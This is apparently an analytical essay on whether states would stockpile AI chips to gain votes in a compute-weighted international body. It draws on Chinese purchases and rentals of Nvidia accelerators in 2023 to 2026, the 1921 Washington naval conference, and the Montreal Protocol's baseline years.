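Nvidia's sales to China nearly doubled just before the October 2023 rule, but its sales elsewhere grew almost as fast, so the increase alone does not show a rush to buy. China's share of Nvidia's sales rose by little more than a percentage point. In early 2025, China's share was slightly below the previous year's average despite very large orders. It would have been about 17% if Nvidia had been able to ship the remaining $2.5 billion of those orders.

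The rush is clear in the orders but barely visible in the deliveries. The ban explains part of the gap. Scarcity probably explains some of it too, because a manufacturer that cannot meet demand decides whose orders to fill and when. In February 2025, Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Nolan that demand for Nvidia's processors exceeded what the company could supply.

These revenue figures are an imperfect measure of Chinese chip purchases. They include gaming cards and other products, and sales are counted by billing country, which may not be where the chips go. Sales billed to Singapore more than doubled in a year, to $9.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia says that over 99% of the controlled data centre computing products billed there were for American customers, but its statement does not name the H20 among those products, so some Chinese purchases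 could be missing from the table.

H20 deliveries to China nearly stopped after April 2025. Nvidia's revenue from China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, from $3.7 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). The US government began to issue H20 licences in July and a few Chinese customers received them, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in that quarter (Fortune, 2025).

Installed chips are the hardest to count because the buyers publish no inventories. The best evidence is what Tencent told its investors in May 2025. Its president, Martin Lau, described "a pretty strong stockpile of chips", according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. He said on the same call that processors were in short supply, according to *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. Tencent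 had cut back on renting its processors to others. It gave priority to advertising and content recommendation, which earn money immediately, and then to training its own models.

Tencent had bought chips earlier than it otherwise might have, but it was using them. It had also found that it could train good models on smaller clusters, so its reserve could support more training than the number of chips alone would suggest. In 2023 Lau expected the company's H800s to last a couple more generations of models, and in 2025 he still expected its high-end chips to last a few more. He was speaking to investors worried about the ban, so he had reason to make Tencent sound well supplied.

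### Was it stockpiling?

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had given companies another reason to buy chips. In January 2025 it released R1, an AI model that matched leading American ones and, by the company's account, had cost far less to build. The release seems to have increased demand for chips in China, although investors at first took it as bad news for Nvidia because they expected efficient models to need fewer chips. Cheap, capable models made it worthwhile to put AI into more products, and every answer to a user takes computing power. Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to its messaging app WeChat in February.

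That month Reuters reported a surge in H20 orders from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Nolan's account of the report in Fortune, the sources attributed the surge mainly to DeepSeek rather than to fear of new restrictions. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run DeepSeek's models. Their purchases are the best evidence that demand for DeepSeek drove the orders, because a company buying its first AI server is unlikely to be hedging against export policy.

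The Nikkei Asia report supports the other reading. The big three began preparing in 2024, before R1 existed, and wanted a year's supply within months. A business that was merely growing would not normally need chips by May that it would use the next winter. Unless it expected a sudden jump in users, it would save money by waiting, since Nvidia releases better products every year.

Both sets of sources have limitations. Reuters spoke to its sources in February, but The Information's $16 billion figure includes orders placed as late as the end of March, when a ban may have seemed closer. Buyers also had a reason to play down any fear of restrictions while they were still trying to obtain chips, because talk of stockpiling might have led Washington to act sooner. Nikkei Asia's executives spoke after the ban, when saying they had foreseen it made them look good.

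Better data could show whether fear of a ban or demand for DeepSeek's models drove the purchases. If it was fear, buyers would be willing to pay extra for early delivery and would hold some chips before they had anywhere to install them. Their orders would drop once the reserve was full, even if no ban came. If it was demand, buyers would use the chips on arrival, new and small buyers would take a large part of the supply, and orders would keep rising as the models spread.

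The public record only partly shows whether these purchases were stockpiling or ordinary demand. Tencent was using its chips, which suggests ordinary demand, although a company can use its chips and still buy extra as a hedge. A later drop in orders would suggest stockpiling, but it cannot be observed because the licence requirement cut off supply first. Nvidia believed that China's market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion, which would make $16 billion of orders in a quarter look less exceptional, but it was arguing against the controls at the time and wanted the market to sound large.

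Deliveries are also inconclusive evidence of stockpiling. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks of 2025, a weekly rate close to double the 2024 average implied by the analysts' estimate. But the H20 only went on sale during 2024, so sales late in that year were presumably well above the average. The acceleration before the ban was therefore smaller than this comparison suggests, and part of it would have happened anyway.

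DeepSeek probably raised the number of chips that the companies wanted, and the expected ban made them want the chips sooner. Nobody has published figures showing how much of the $16 billion was due to each. It is similarly unclear how much of the 2023 orders was due to ChatGPT and how much to expected controls.

### What carries over to votes

These companies bought chips to use them, and they hurried because they might lose their supply. No government in this history bought chips to gain votes. The case is still fairly strong evidence of how quickly buyers react to a rule they expect, even if only part of the buying was anticipatory.

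The three large Chinese companies were preparing months before the US restricted H20 sales to China, and they placed their biggest orders while newspapers still disagreed about whether the restriction would come. Negotiators who circulated a draft voting formula and a reference date would give buyers a far clearer signal.

In three months, Chinese companies ordered H20s worth more than half of the $29 billion that would end American control at a 70% threshold, based on Epoch AI's newer compute shares. The money came from their own budgets. The comparison overstates how much compute they were buying, because the $29 billion covers complete data centres at American prices, and the H20 offered little raw speed for its price. Even so, it is hard to argue that a determined state could not afford such purchases.

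Chinese companies received far fewer chips than they ordered in 2025. If an international body that weighted votes by compute counted only installed chips, a similar rush would gain China perhaps a third of what its companies ordered, and less if some of the delivered chips had not been installed by the reference date. If the body accepted purchase contracts, a state could inflate its holdings at almost no cost by ordering chips it never expected to receive. The US government controlled both the timing of its rule and the supply of chips, and it cut the rush short by acting without warning. An international body would find this much harder, because the states that stood to gain from early purchases would be present when it chose the date.

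The rush to buy H20 chips suggests that companies wanted to serve customers rather than gain votes. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that the H20's design suits inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Washington's April 2025 rule singled out the chip's memory bandwidth and its connections to other chips, which made it useful despite its low processing power. Those features would have earned no votes if votes were allocated by operations per second.

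Because compute holdings include privately owned chips, ByteDance's orders would have raised China's share of the vote whether or not anyone in the Chinese government had thought about voting. A government that wanted more votes might only need to offer cheap loans or a tax break to companies that were already buying chips, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary industrial policy.

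ByteDance and Tencent could easily foresee that without more chips there would be models they could not train and services they could not run. The chips would earn back their price even if the ban never came. A finance ministry would have to decide how much to pay for a slightly larger share of a vote that might be years away, under a formula that the other members might still change. The purchases of 2022 to 2025 don't show how much a government would pay for that, or whether any would pay at all.

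## Rented capacity and chips waiting in Hong Kong, 2026

In January 2026 Washington made it legal again to export one of Nvidia's better accelerators to China, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Chinese companies continued renting chips in other countries, and in November they hurried to reserve more because they expected Washington to restrict renting too. The pattern had been simpler from 2022 to 2025, when companies rushed to buy chips and the American government restricted sales.

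### A ceiling tied to American sales

The accelerator was Nvidia's H200, which the United States had barred from China until late 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are both under these limits.

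An exporter also has to show that, for each product, the total processing performance exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the day the exporter applies. If American customers have received 1,000 of a chip since its launch and China has received none, exporters can ask to send 500 at once, and every two further American shipments allow one more.

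At the ceiling, China would hold a third of the two countries' combined stock of that chip. If the same ratio applied to every accelerator and only the two countries voted, China could block a decision that needed 70% of the vote. But each product has its own ceiling, and the bureau still refuses licences for the best American chips by default.

In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, calculated how many chips the ratio could allow. Using Epoch AI's data on chip sales, it estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85% of them to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips. Adding the AMD chip brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. If exporters also sold every other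 chip that the rule newly allows, such as the H100, the total would reach 2.3 million.

CNAS had to estimate how many of Nvidia's chips of that generation were H200s and how many of them stayed in the United States, and the ceiling is proportional to each estimate. The ceiling is also not firm, because the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the threshold. CNAS, which wants strong controls, regards the rule more as a statement of current policy than as a constraint.

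American customers switched to newer chips in early 2025, so their cumulative purchases of the H200 have levelled off, and so has the Chinese allowance tied to them. America's total computing power keeps rising, so a ratio applied to one ageing product can't hold the two countries' total holdings in a fixed proportion. If votes had followed compute, the rule would have offered China one large gain, which later American purchases would have diluted.

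The exporter must also certify that sales to China don't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly certify this, since the largest maker of the memory these chips need had already sold its output through 2026. If CNAS is right, some of China's chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, and each of those would shift the voting shares more than a chip made without displacing an American order.

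### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing turned out to limit H200 imports more than Washington did. According to CNAS, Chinese customs reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, described the customs measure as a temporary halt. Beijing published no formal ban. CNAS suggests that this vagueness, intended or not, preserved some of China's leverage before an April summit with Donald Trump, helped domestic producers such as Huawei keep their customers, and left Beijing free to cut off American imports once its own industry no longer needed them.

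In July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report that cited two people familiar with the matter and was published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in the previous few months. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large imports.

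Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, when Washington still banned the chip. At roughly $112,000 per chip, one unit of the worked example would cost over $22 billion, more than twice as much as a complete American data centre of the same capacity. The price comes from a single source and an unofficial market, and buying a whole unit there would push it higher.

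ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the American limits. Reuters put the combined list price at over $35 billion, more than twice the value of the H20 orders of early 2025. That averages just under $12,000 a card, close to the price of an H20. The orders may reflect ordinary demand more than fear of a new rule. Weaker cards would also count for less if compute were measured by speed, and many of the orders may go undelivered, as the H20 orders did.

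The table converts the H200 figures into the units of the worked example. The first column of units uses the world stock in May 2026, and the second uses the stock projected for November, which is 80% larger.

| Quantity | H200-equivalents | Units, May stock | Units, November stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's ceiling for the H200 and MI325X | 890,000 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| CNAS's ceiling for all newly allowed chips | 2.3 million | 11.5 | 6.4 |
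| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Chinese import approvals, as reported in July | under 200,000 | under 1 | under 0.6 |
| China's own production in 2026, CNAS's estimate | 390,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With Epoch AI's newer compute shares, 2.9 extra units outside the United States would end American control at a 70% threshold. The Hong Kong chips would have been just enough to do this given the stock in May, but well short of enough by November. A stockpile bought for votes quickly loses voting weight while the rest of the world keeps buying chips.

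### Would votes change Beijing's calculation?

China, the second-largest holder of AI computing power, could legally have bought hundreds of thousands of accelerators in 2026, and its companies were paying very high prices for the few that got through. The government still kept most of them out of the mainland because it did not want to rely more on American technology. This is evidence against assuming that every state would stockpile chips up to its limit.

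However, few other governments have the same reason to hold back, because most have no large chip industry to protect. China's restraint was also incomplete, since Chinese companies still obtained chips through intermediaries and rented others abroad. And if Chinese buyers have already paid for the chips in Hong Kong, Beijing has a reserve that it could bring in just by telling customs to clear it.

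A share of the vote would probably have changed Beijing's decision, though this is a judgement, since no government has faced the choice. Beijing worries about dependence because a company that builds its services on Nvidia's chips and software needs a continuing supply, which Washington can cut off. A chip that only has to count toward a vote creates much less dependence. The government could import such chips and leave them in a warehouse, if the rule counted idle chips, or reserve them for training and leave inference to Huawei. The approvals reported in July already divided training and inference in roughly that way.

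However, Beijing might prefer to subsidise Huawei, since Chinese-made chips would earn votes too, although CNAS's estimate of Chinese output is less than half of what the American ratio allows. The US government also collects a 25% tariff on every H200 when it passes through an American laboratory for testing, so China would be paying a rival for votes.

Washington would also be unlikely to keep selling. It allowed exports of up to half of American sales when the chips gave China only computing power. If they also gave China votes, the US government would have a strong reason to lower that limit as soon as a draft formula appeared. Beijing could foresee this and would have reason to clear the Hong Kong chips early, before negotiators agreed on a reference date. Beijing seems much less likely to give up its industrial policy for a long buying race that the United States could stop at any time.

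### From buying chips to renting them

A Chinese company that can't import an accelerator can rent remote access to one in a foreign data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand shifted to rented capacity as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing capacity to Chinese customers. It was unclear whether the rules allowed this. According to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, but BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service.

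By 2026, China rented a large part of its AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access provided 24% of it and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports. A count of chips on Chinese soil would miss the rented part. If the 10 units in Epoch AI's newer split are the other 76%, China rents about 3.2 units abroad, and crediting them to China would raise its share to about 13%. With the older figure of 15 units, China rents about 4.7 units, which would take it well past the veto it just misses under the 85% rule. These figures are rough because they combine estimates from different organisations.

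Chinese companies own some chips abroad outright. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau issued licensing guidance after questions arose about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired advanced processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A count by location would credit those chips to Malaysia too. Which states hold a blocking share could depend on whether votes for rented and offshore chips go to the country where the chips are located, the owner's country or the user's country.

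In November, Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure rented capacity because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict their remote use of advanced chips, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report of 12 November (carried by The Business Times as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had reportedly discussed locking in capacity abroad, other companies had contacted data centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering similar steps.

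This evidence is weaker than the H20 orders of 2025 because Reuters described discussions and inquiries, not signed contracts or quantities. The companies had also had a warning much earlier, in January, when the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. The Senate had still not approved it in late November. The rush began only after a scandal, perhaps because a bill can wait in Congress for years. Buyers preparing for a vote might likewise ignore a distant proposal and then hurry when something made it look imminent.

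Four days after the report, on 16 November, the bureau released a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains its main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together.
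- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for customers with American headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.
- Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with access above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, which means by 17 February 2027, or stop.

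The rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

A company that reserved a large amount of capacity on 12 November gained about three months of use, unless its data centre obtained a licence. Owning chips gave more protection in 2025, when the H20s that had reached China before the ban stayed there. The new rule applies to chips already installed abroad, and the bureau argues that its 2023 restrictions already covered renting to Chinese companies. If votes followed the capacity a state could use, the government that licensed the data centres could take votes from another state within a few months.

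Chip sellers went further than the rule required, telling companies that rent out AI chips to exclude Chinese customers altogether if they wanted to keep buying, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. Some sellers were already looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served China. The Chinese AI company Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and Zhipu AI had yet to release a model planned for November.

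On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule also strengthened Beijing's argument for relying on domestic suppliers. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), the chip designer Biren Technology said it had already replaced the relevant foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones.

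In Malaysia, the largest centre for this trade, the trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A count of holdings would need such records. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American companies could take over the capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. It also warns that the crackdown could set off a rush to smuggle the chips into China. Beijing would then have to decide whether to declare chips that Chinese customers had previously rented abroad.

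## The Washington naval conference: which ships counted

At the Washington naval conference, held from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922, the governments that owned the warships negotiated the rule themselves, whereas in the chip cases one government set the rule and everyone else reacted to it. Much of the argument concerned which ships counted. The treaty they signed fixed the fleet each power could keep. It did not allocate votes, so it is not evidence of how much a state would spend to gain them, but it is a close precedent for turning rivals' existing stocks into agreed shares.

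### Stopping at once

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the conference by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan immediately stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time) and start no more for at least ten years. His plan measured naval strength by capital-ship tonnage and allotted other warships in proportion (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

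The United States would scrap 15 unfinished ships that would have totalled 618,000 tons, on which it had already spent over $330 million, and 15 older ships totalling 227,740 tons. Britain would give up four new ships totalling 172,000 tons. Japan would give up seven new ships totalling nearly 290,000 tons and eight more that it had planned but not begun. Britain and Japan would also scrap older ships.

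For cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers, Hughes set the cut-off at 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke. Navies could finish any of these ships whose keels they had laid by then. The date left no time to lay extra keels, just as buyers had no time to stock up on chips before the first American controls in 2022.

### What "existing strength" meant

Hughes wanted the limits to reflect the navies' existing strength, including unfinished ships. The Australian Press Association explained in November 1921 that a 50% complete ship counted as half a ship of its size. Hughes defended the result in a cable to his ambassador in Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*. He wrote that the ratio between the American and Japanese fleets on this measure was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and that he had offered 10 to 6 to be generous. With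 Britain equal to the United States, the ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3.

The choice of which ships to count made a large difference. The tonnages in Hughes's proposal and the final treaty allow a rough comparison, once about 21,000 tons are added for *Settsu*, an old Japanese battleship.

| What counts | United States | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
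| Finished ships, old and new | 728,000 tons | 482,000 tons | 66% |
| Finished ships, without the new battleship *Mutsu* | 728,000 tons | 448,000 tons | 62% |
| All ships, with unfinished ones at full planned size | 1,346,000 tons | 737,000 tons | 55% |
| All ships, if American ones in progress were half built and Japanese ones a quarter built | 1,037,000 tons | 546,000 tons | 53% |

The completion rates in the last row are invented, because Hughes's proposal does not give one for each ship. They show how he could have arrived at a figure nearer 50% than 60%. For two of the Japanese ships on his list, builders had only assembled material. The United States proposed counting unfinished ships, and it benefited from this method because it had by far the most tonnage under construction.

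Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength, which its planners considered the minimum for winning a war. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, publicly asked for slightly more than 60%, citing Japan's geographical position. Hughes answered that a ratio based on national needs would bring back competitive building. His reply has some merit, since any state can claim large needs. But a count of finished ships would have supported Kato's claim without an appeal to needs.

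Kato accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. Japan also benefited from a term outside the formula. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) barred the three powers from adding fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made an American or British attack on Japan harder. China might likewise accept a small compute weight in return for concessions elsewhere.

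### The battleship *Mutsu*

Japan built *Mutsu* partly with donations from schoolchildren. It laid the ship down in June 1918, launched it in May 1920 and commissioned it on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the conference opened. Hughes's list nevertheless described it as "launched" and put it among the unfinished ships Japan should scrap. According to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, Japanese newspapers objected that the navy had already commissioned *Mutsu*, which put it in the same position as the *California*, an American battleship Hughes meant to keep.

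The Australian Press Association reported in December that Japan had accepted the ratio unconditionally, but that Kato had pleaded to keep *Mutsu* because of strong public feeling in Japan. After a long meeting on 13 December, Hughes agreed. So did Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, provided the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage to make room. Japan gave up *Settsu* in return.

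Hughes then had to compensate the other two navies. In the official statement printed in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, he said that the ships differed little in tonnage but considerably in efficiency. *Mutsu* and its sister ship *Nagato* were "post-Jutland" ships, whose designs took account of the 1916 naval battle. Under his original plan, the United States would have had one such ship, *Maryland*, and Britain only *Hood*, which was partly of the new type.

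The United States could therefore finish two battleships that were about 90% complete, in exchange for scrapping *North Dakota* and *Delaware*. Hughes's statement named the two unfinished ships as *Colorado* and *Washington*, but the navy eventually kept *West Virginia* instead of *Washington*. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and would scrap four older ones when the new ships were finished. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, told reporters that this suited Britain better than the original plan.

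The treaty's figures show what the exchange did to the three fleets.

| | Ships kept at first | After the exchange | Limit after replacement, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 500,650 tons | 18 ships, 525,850 tons | 15 ships, 525,000 tons |
| British Empire | 22 ships, 580,450 tons | 20 ships, 558,950 tons | 15 ships, 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 10 ships, 301,320 tons | 10 ships, 301,320 tons | 9 ships, 315,000 tons |
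| Japan as a share of the US | 60% | 57% | 60% |

The 5:5:3 ratio was thus a target for 1942, and the actual fleets would differ from it for twenty years. An American naval officer pointed out in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* that Britain would lead the United States by about one capital ship until the replacement programme was complete.

Total tonnage hardly changed, but the number of modern ships rose. Navy General Board, a naval history site, traces all five battleships that the treaty allowed beyond Hughes's opening plan to Japan's insistence on keeping *Mutsu*. Under that plan, the three navies would have had three ships of the newest type between them, counting *Hood*. They ended up with eight. An exception for one ship on the reference date had led the treaty to allow four more, including two that did not exist when the conference began.

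The construction dates give little support to the idea that Japan hurried *Mutsu* into service to beat the conference. *Mutsu* took almost seventeen months from launch to commissioning, whereas *Nagato* had taken about a year. The American government sent out its invitations only in August 1921, more than a year after *Mutsu*'s launch, so the conference cannot have influenced most of the work. Japan could still have brought the commissioning forward by a few weeks, since a navy can commission a ship before it is finished. A forecast of the completion date made before the invitations went out would be better evidence than the launch dates.

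Japan certainly had an incentive to finish *Mutsu* quickly. The ship made up 11% of the tonnage that Japan kept, and a few weeks' delay would have weakened the case for saving it. But a battleship took more than three years to build, so only one that was nearly finished could be completed in time to count. Accelerators reach buyers much faster, as the H20 deliveries of early 2025 showed, which leaves far more room to stockpile them between the announcement of a conference and its reference date.

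### Building moved to cruisers

Hughes also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed a total of 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, the same 5:5:3 ratio. Salmond's report to the New Zealand government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), explains why the proposal failed. Britain had needed about 3,000 vessels to counter German submarines in the war, and it asked the conference to ban submarines. When the other powers refused, the British delegation would not accept a limit on the ships that hunted submarines.

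The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but any navy could build as many cruisers as it liked. Navies that might have settled for smaller ships soon built up to these limits because their rivals were doing so.

Competition soon began in the classes of ship that the treaty did not limit. A 1922 trade journal in the digital archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes reported that Japan's programme in these classes came to 140 vessels totalling more than 200,000 tons, against 52 vessels totalling 116,000 tons for the United States. That was over 1.7 times the American tonnage, while the treaty held Japan to 0.6 times the American tonnage in capital ships. The treaty did not cause all of this building, since every fleet needed destroyers and submarines anyway, but money that could no longer be spent on battleships was available for other ships.

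The Washington treaty set no total limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The powers tried to agree on limits at Geneva in 1927 and failed. According to Hall (1982), a thesis on naval limitation, Anglo-American relations reached their lowest point after that conference and a failed Anglo-French compromise. The London treaty set total limits for all three classes in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty.

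Even then, Japan could spend money on naval aircraft, which neither treaty limited. Hughes had left aircraft out because navies could easily adapt certain commercial types for military use. The Washington treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so lighter carriers did not count towards a navy's carrier allowance. Japan designed *Ryujo* to fall below that limit, and the London treaty then removed the exemption.

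### Half-built data centres and chips near the line

A body that weighted votes by compute would face the *Mutsu* problem with every data centre under construction. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 units in the worked example based on the May 2026 stock. Ending American control at a 70% threshold takes 2.9 units on Epoch AI's newer shares. If only sites working on the reference date counted, a site as large as New Carlisle but outside the United States could end American control by opening one day before that date instead of one day after. Its government would have a strong reason to declare it open early, and other governments would have a strong reason to send inspectors.

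Hughes's method avoids this sharp cutoff, because a half-finished site counts as half. (The treaty on refrigerant gases instead exempted unfinished factories.) But completion is harder to define for a data centre than for a ship. A site can have walls, cooling and power but no accelerators, so a share based on money spent would award votes for computing power that the site doesn't yet have. Governments could also start many sites cheaply just before the count. Hughes's plan dealt with a similar trick by forbidding navies to make hulls, engines or guns for a replacement ship before they had authorised it.

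Counting construction in progress would probably favour the United States again. Given the site costs quoted earlier, the sevenfold American lead in data centre spending would mean about an elevenfold lead in chips, well above the present gap in computing power. China would presumably argue that only working chips should count, much as Japan could have argued for counting only finished ships.

The shift to cruisers is a less exact parallel because the incentive is reversed. Navies wanted ships that fell outside the count, since counted tonnage used up their allowance, whereas a government seeking votes wants its chips to count. If the rule recognised only accelerators above a certain speed, manufacturers would make chips just fast enough to qualify, much as navies settled on the 10,000-ton cruiser.

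Chips just under the counting threshold would become attractive if counted chips brought burdens as well as votes, such as inspections or a duty to switch them off during a halt, or if votes were capped and a state had already reached the cap. Governments could then build up weaker accelerators, or graphics cards like the RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies ordered in 2026, without affecting the count. Hughes's reason for leaving out aircraft applies here too, since graphics cards are sold for ordinary work and can also run AI models. The naval powers took eight years to bring cruisers under a total limit. If drafters leave a class of chip uncounted, they may want a way to add it later without a new treaty.

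### Does AI have an equivalent of tonnage?

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses the Washington treaty as a warning in *AI Dialogue with China*, written before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It says that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, reveals little about what the model can do, and that outsiders can't tell whether a research programme complies with a treaty.

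This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what AI systems can do. It is a much weaker objection to compute-weighted voting, which requires counting chips without measuring any model's abilities. The remaining difficulty is finding the chips and deciding whose they are.

Tonnage was not a good measure of capability either. Hughes said that ships of similar tonnage could differ considerably in efficiency, and he allowed four more battleships for that reason. Tonnage worked because all the powers could calculate it and were willing to accept it. H100-equivalents could work for the same reason, but they would have the same weakness. A state whose chips had poor memory or were several years old would have grounds to ask for compensation.

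R Street's objection still raises a problem for the case for weighting, which treats chips as a sign of who could restart frontier training. If better algorithms let a state with few chips catch up, its small vote would understate what it could do, and it would have less reason to accept the result.

The institute also argues that the treaty only reorganised naval competition in favour of the state willing to leave. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around limits that no longer bound it. That may be too harsh, because Congress had shown little enthusiasm for finishing the American building programme, and without the treaty Japan might well have had a fleet more than 60% the size of the American one. A state that left a compute-weighted body would also lose more than Japan did, because it would give up its say over when everyone else could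 resume training, while Japan gave up little except the limits on its rivals.

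## Baseline years for refrigerant gases, 1986 and 2020 to 2022

The Washington powers argued over ships that were already built or under construction. Governments limiting refrigerant gases instead had to choose which years of factory output to count. In 1987 they chose 1986 as the baseline for developed countries, and in 2016 they chose 2020 to 2022 for China, years that had not yet begun. Neither agreement allocated votes, but the second shows what producers do when they know years ahead that their output will set their later share.

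### A year nobody could change

The first limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that cooled refrigerators and destroyed the ozone layer. States signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September 1987, and developed countries' cuts started from their 1986 levels. To get a country's production baseline, officials multiply its 1986 output of each gas by the gas's ozone-depleting potential and add up the results:

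baseline = sum over all gases of (1986 production × ozone-depleting potential)

A producer could have gained by making more in 1986, but only by guessing correctly that 1986 would be the year. By the time of signature, the only output still open to argument was that of factories under construction. Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets a developed country add such a factory's output to its 1986 figure if it meets four conditions:

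- The factory was under construction, or the builder had a contract, before 16 September 1987.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The builder finishes it by 31 December 1990.
- Its output does not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The second condition made a late rush useless. A government that saw the treaty coming in the summer of 1987 could still have signed a contract, but it was too late to pass the required law, which had to date from before 1987. A general rule also gave the parties less reason to argue about individual factories, as the naval powers had argued about *Mutsu*.

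### Years announced in advance

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not harm the ozone layer, so manufacturers adopted them to replace the older gases. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them too. The Kigali Amendment measures HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The UN Environment Programme's *Annex F* gives the baseline formulas, each of which includes an allowance for HCFCs, the intermediate generation of gases that HFCs were replacing.

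| Countries | Baseline | First limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | Average HFCs in 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 |
| China and most developing countries | Average HFCs in 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 |
| India and some others | Average HFCs in 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028 |

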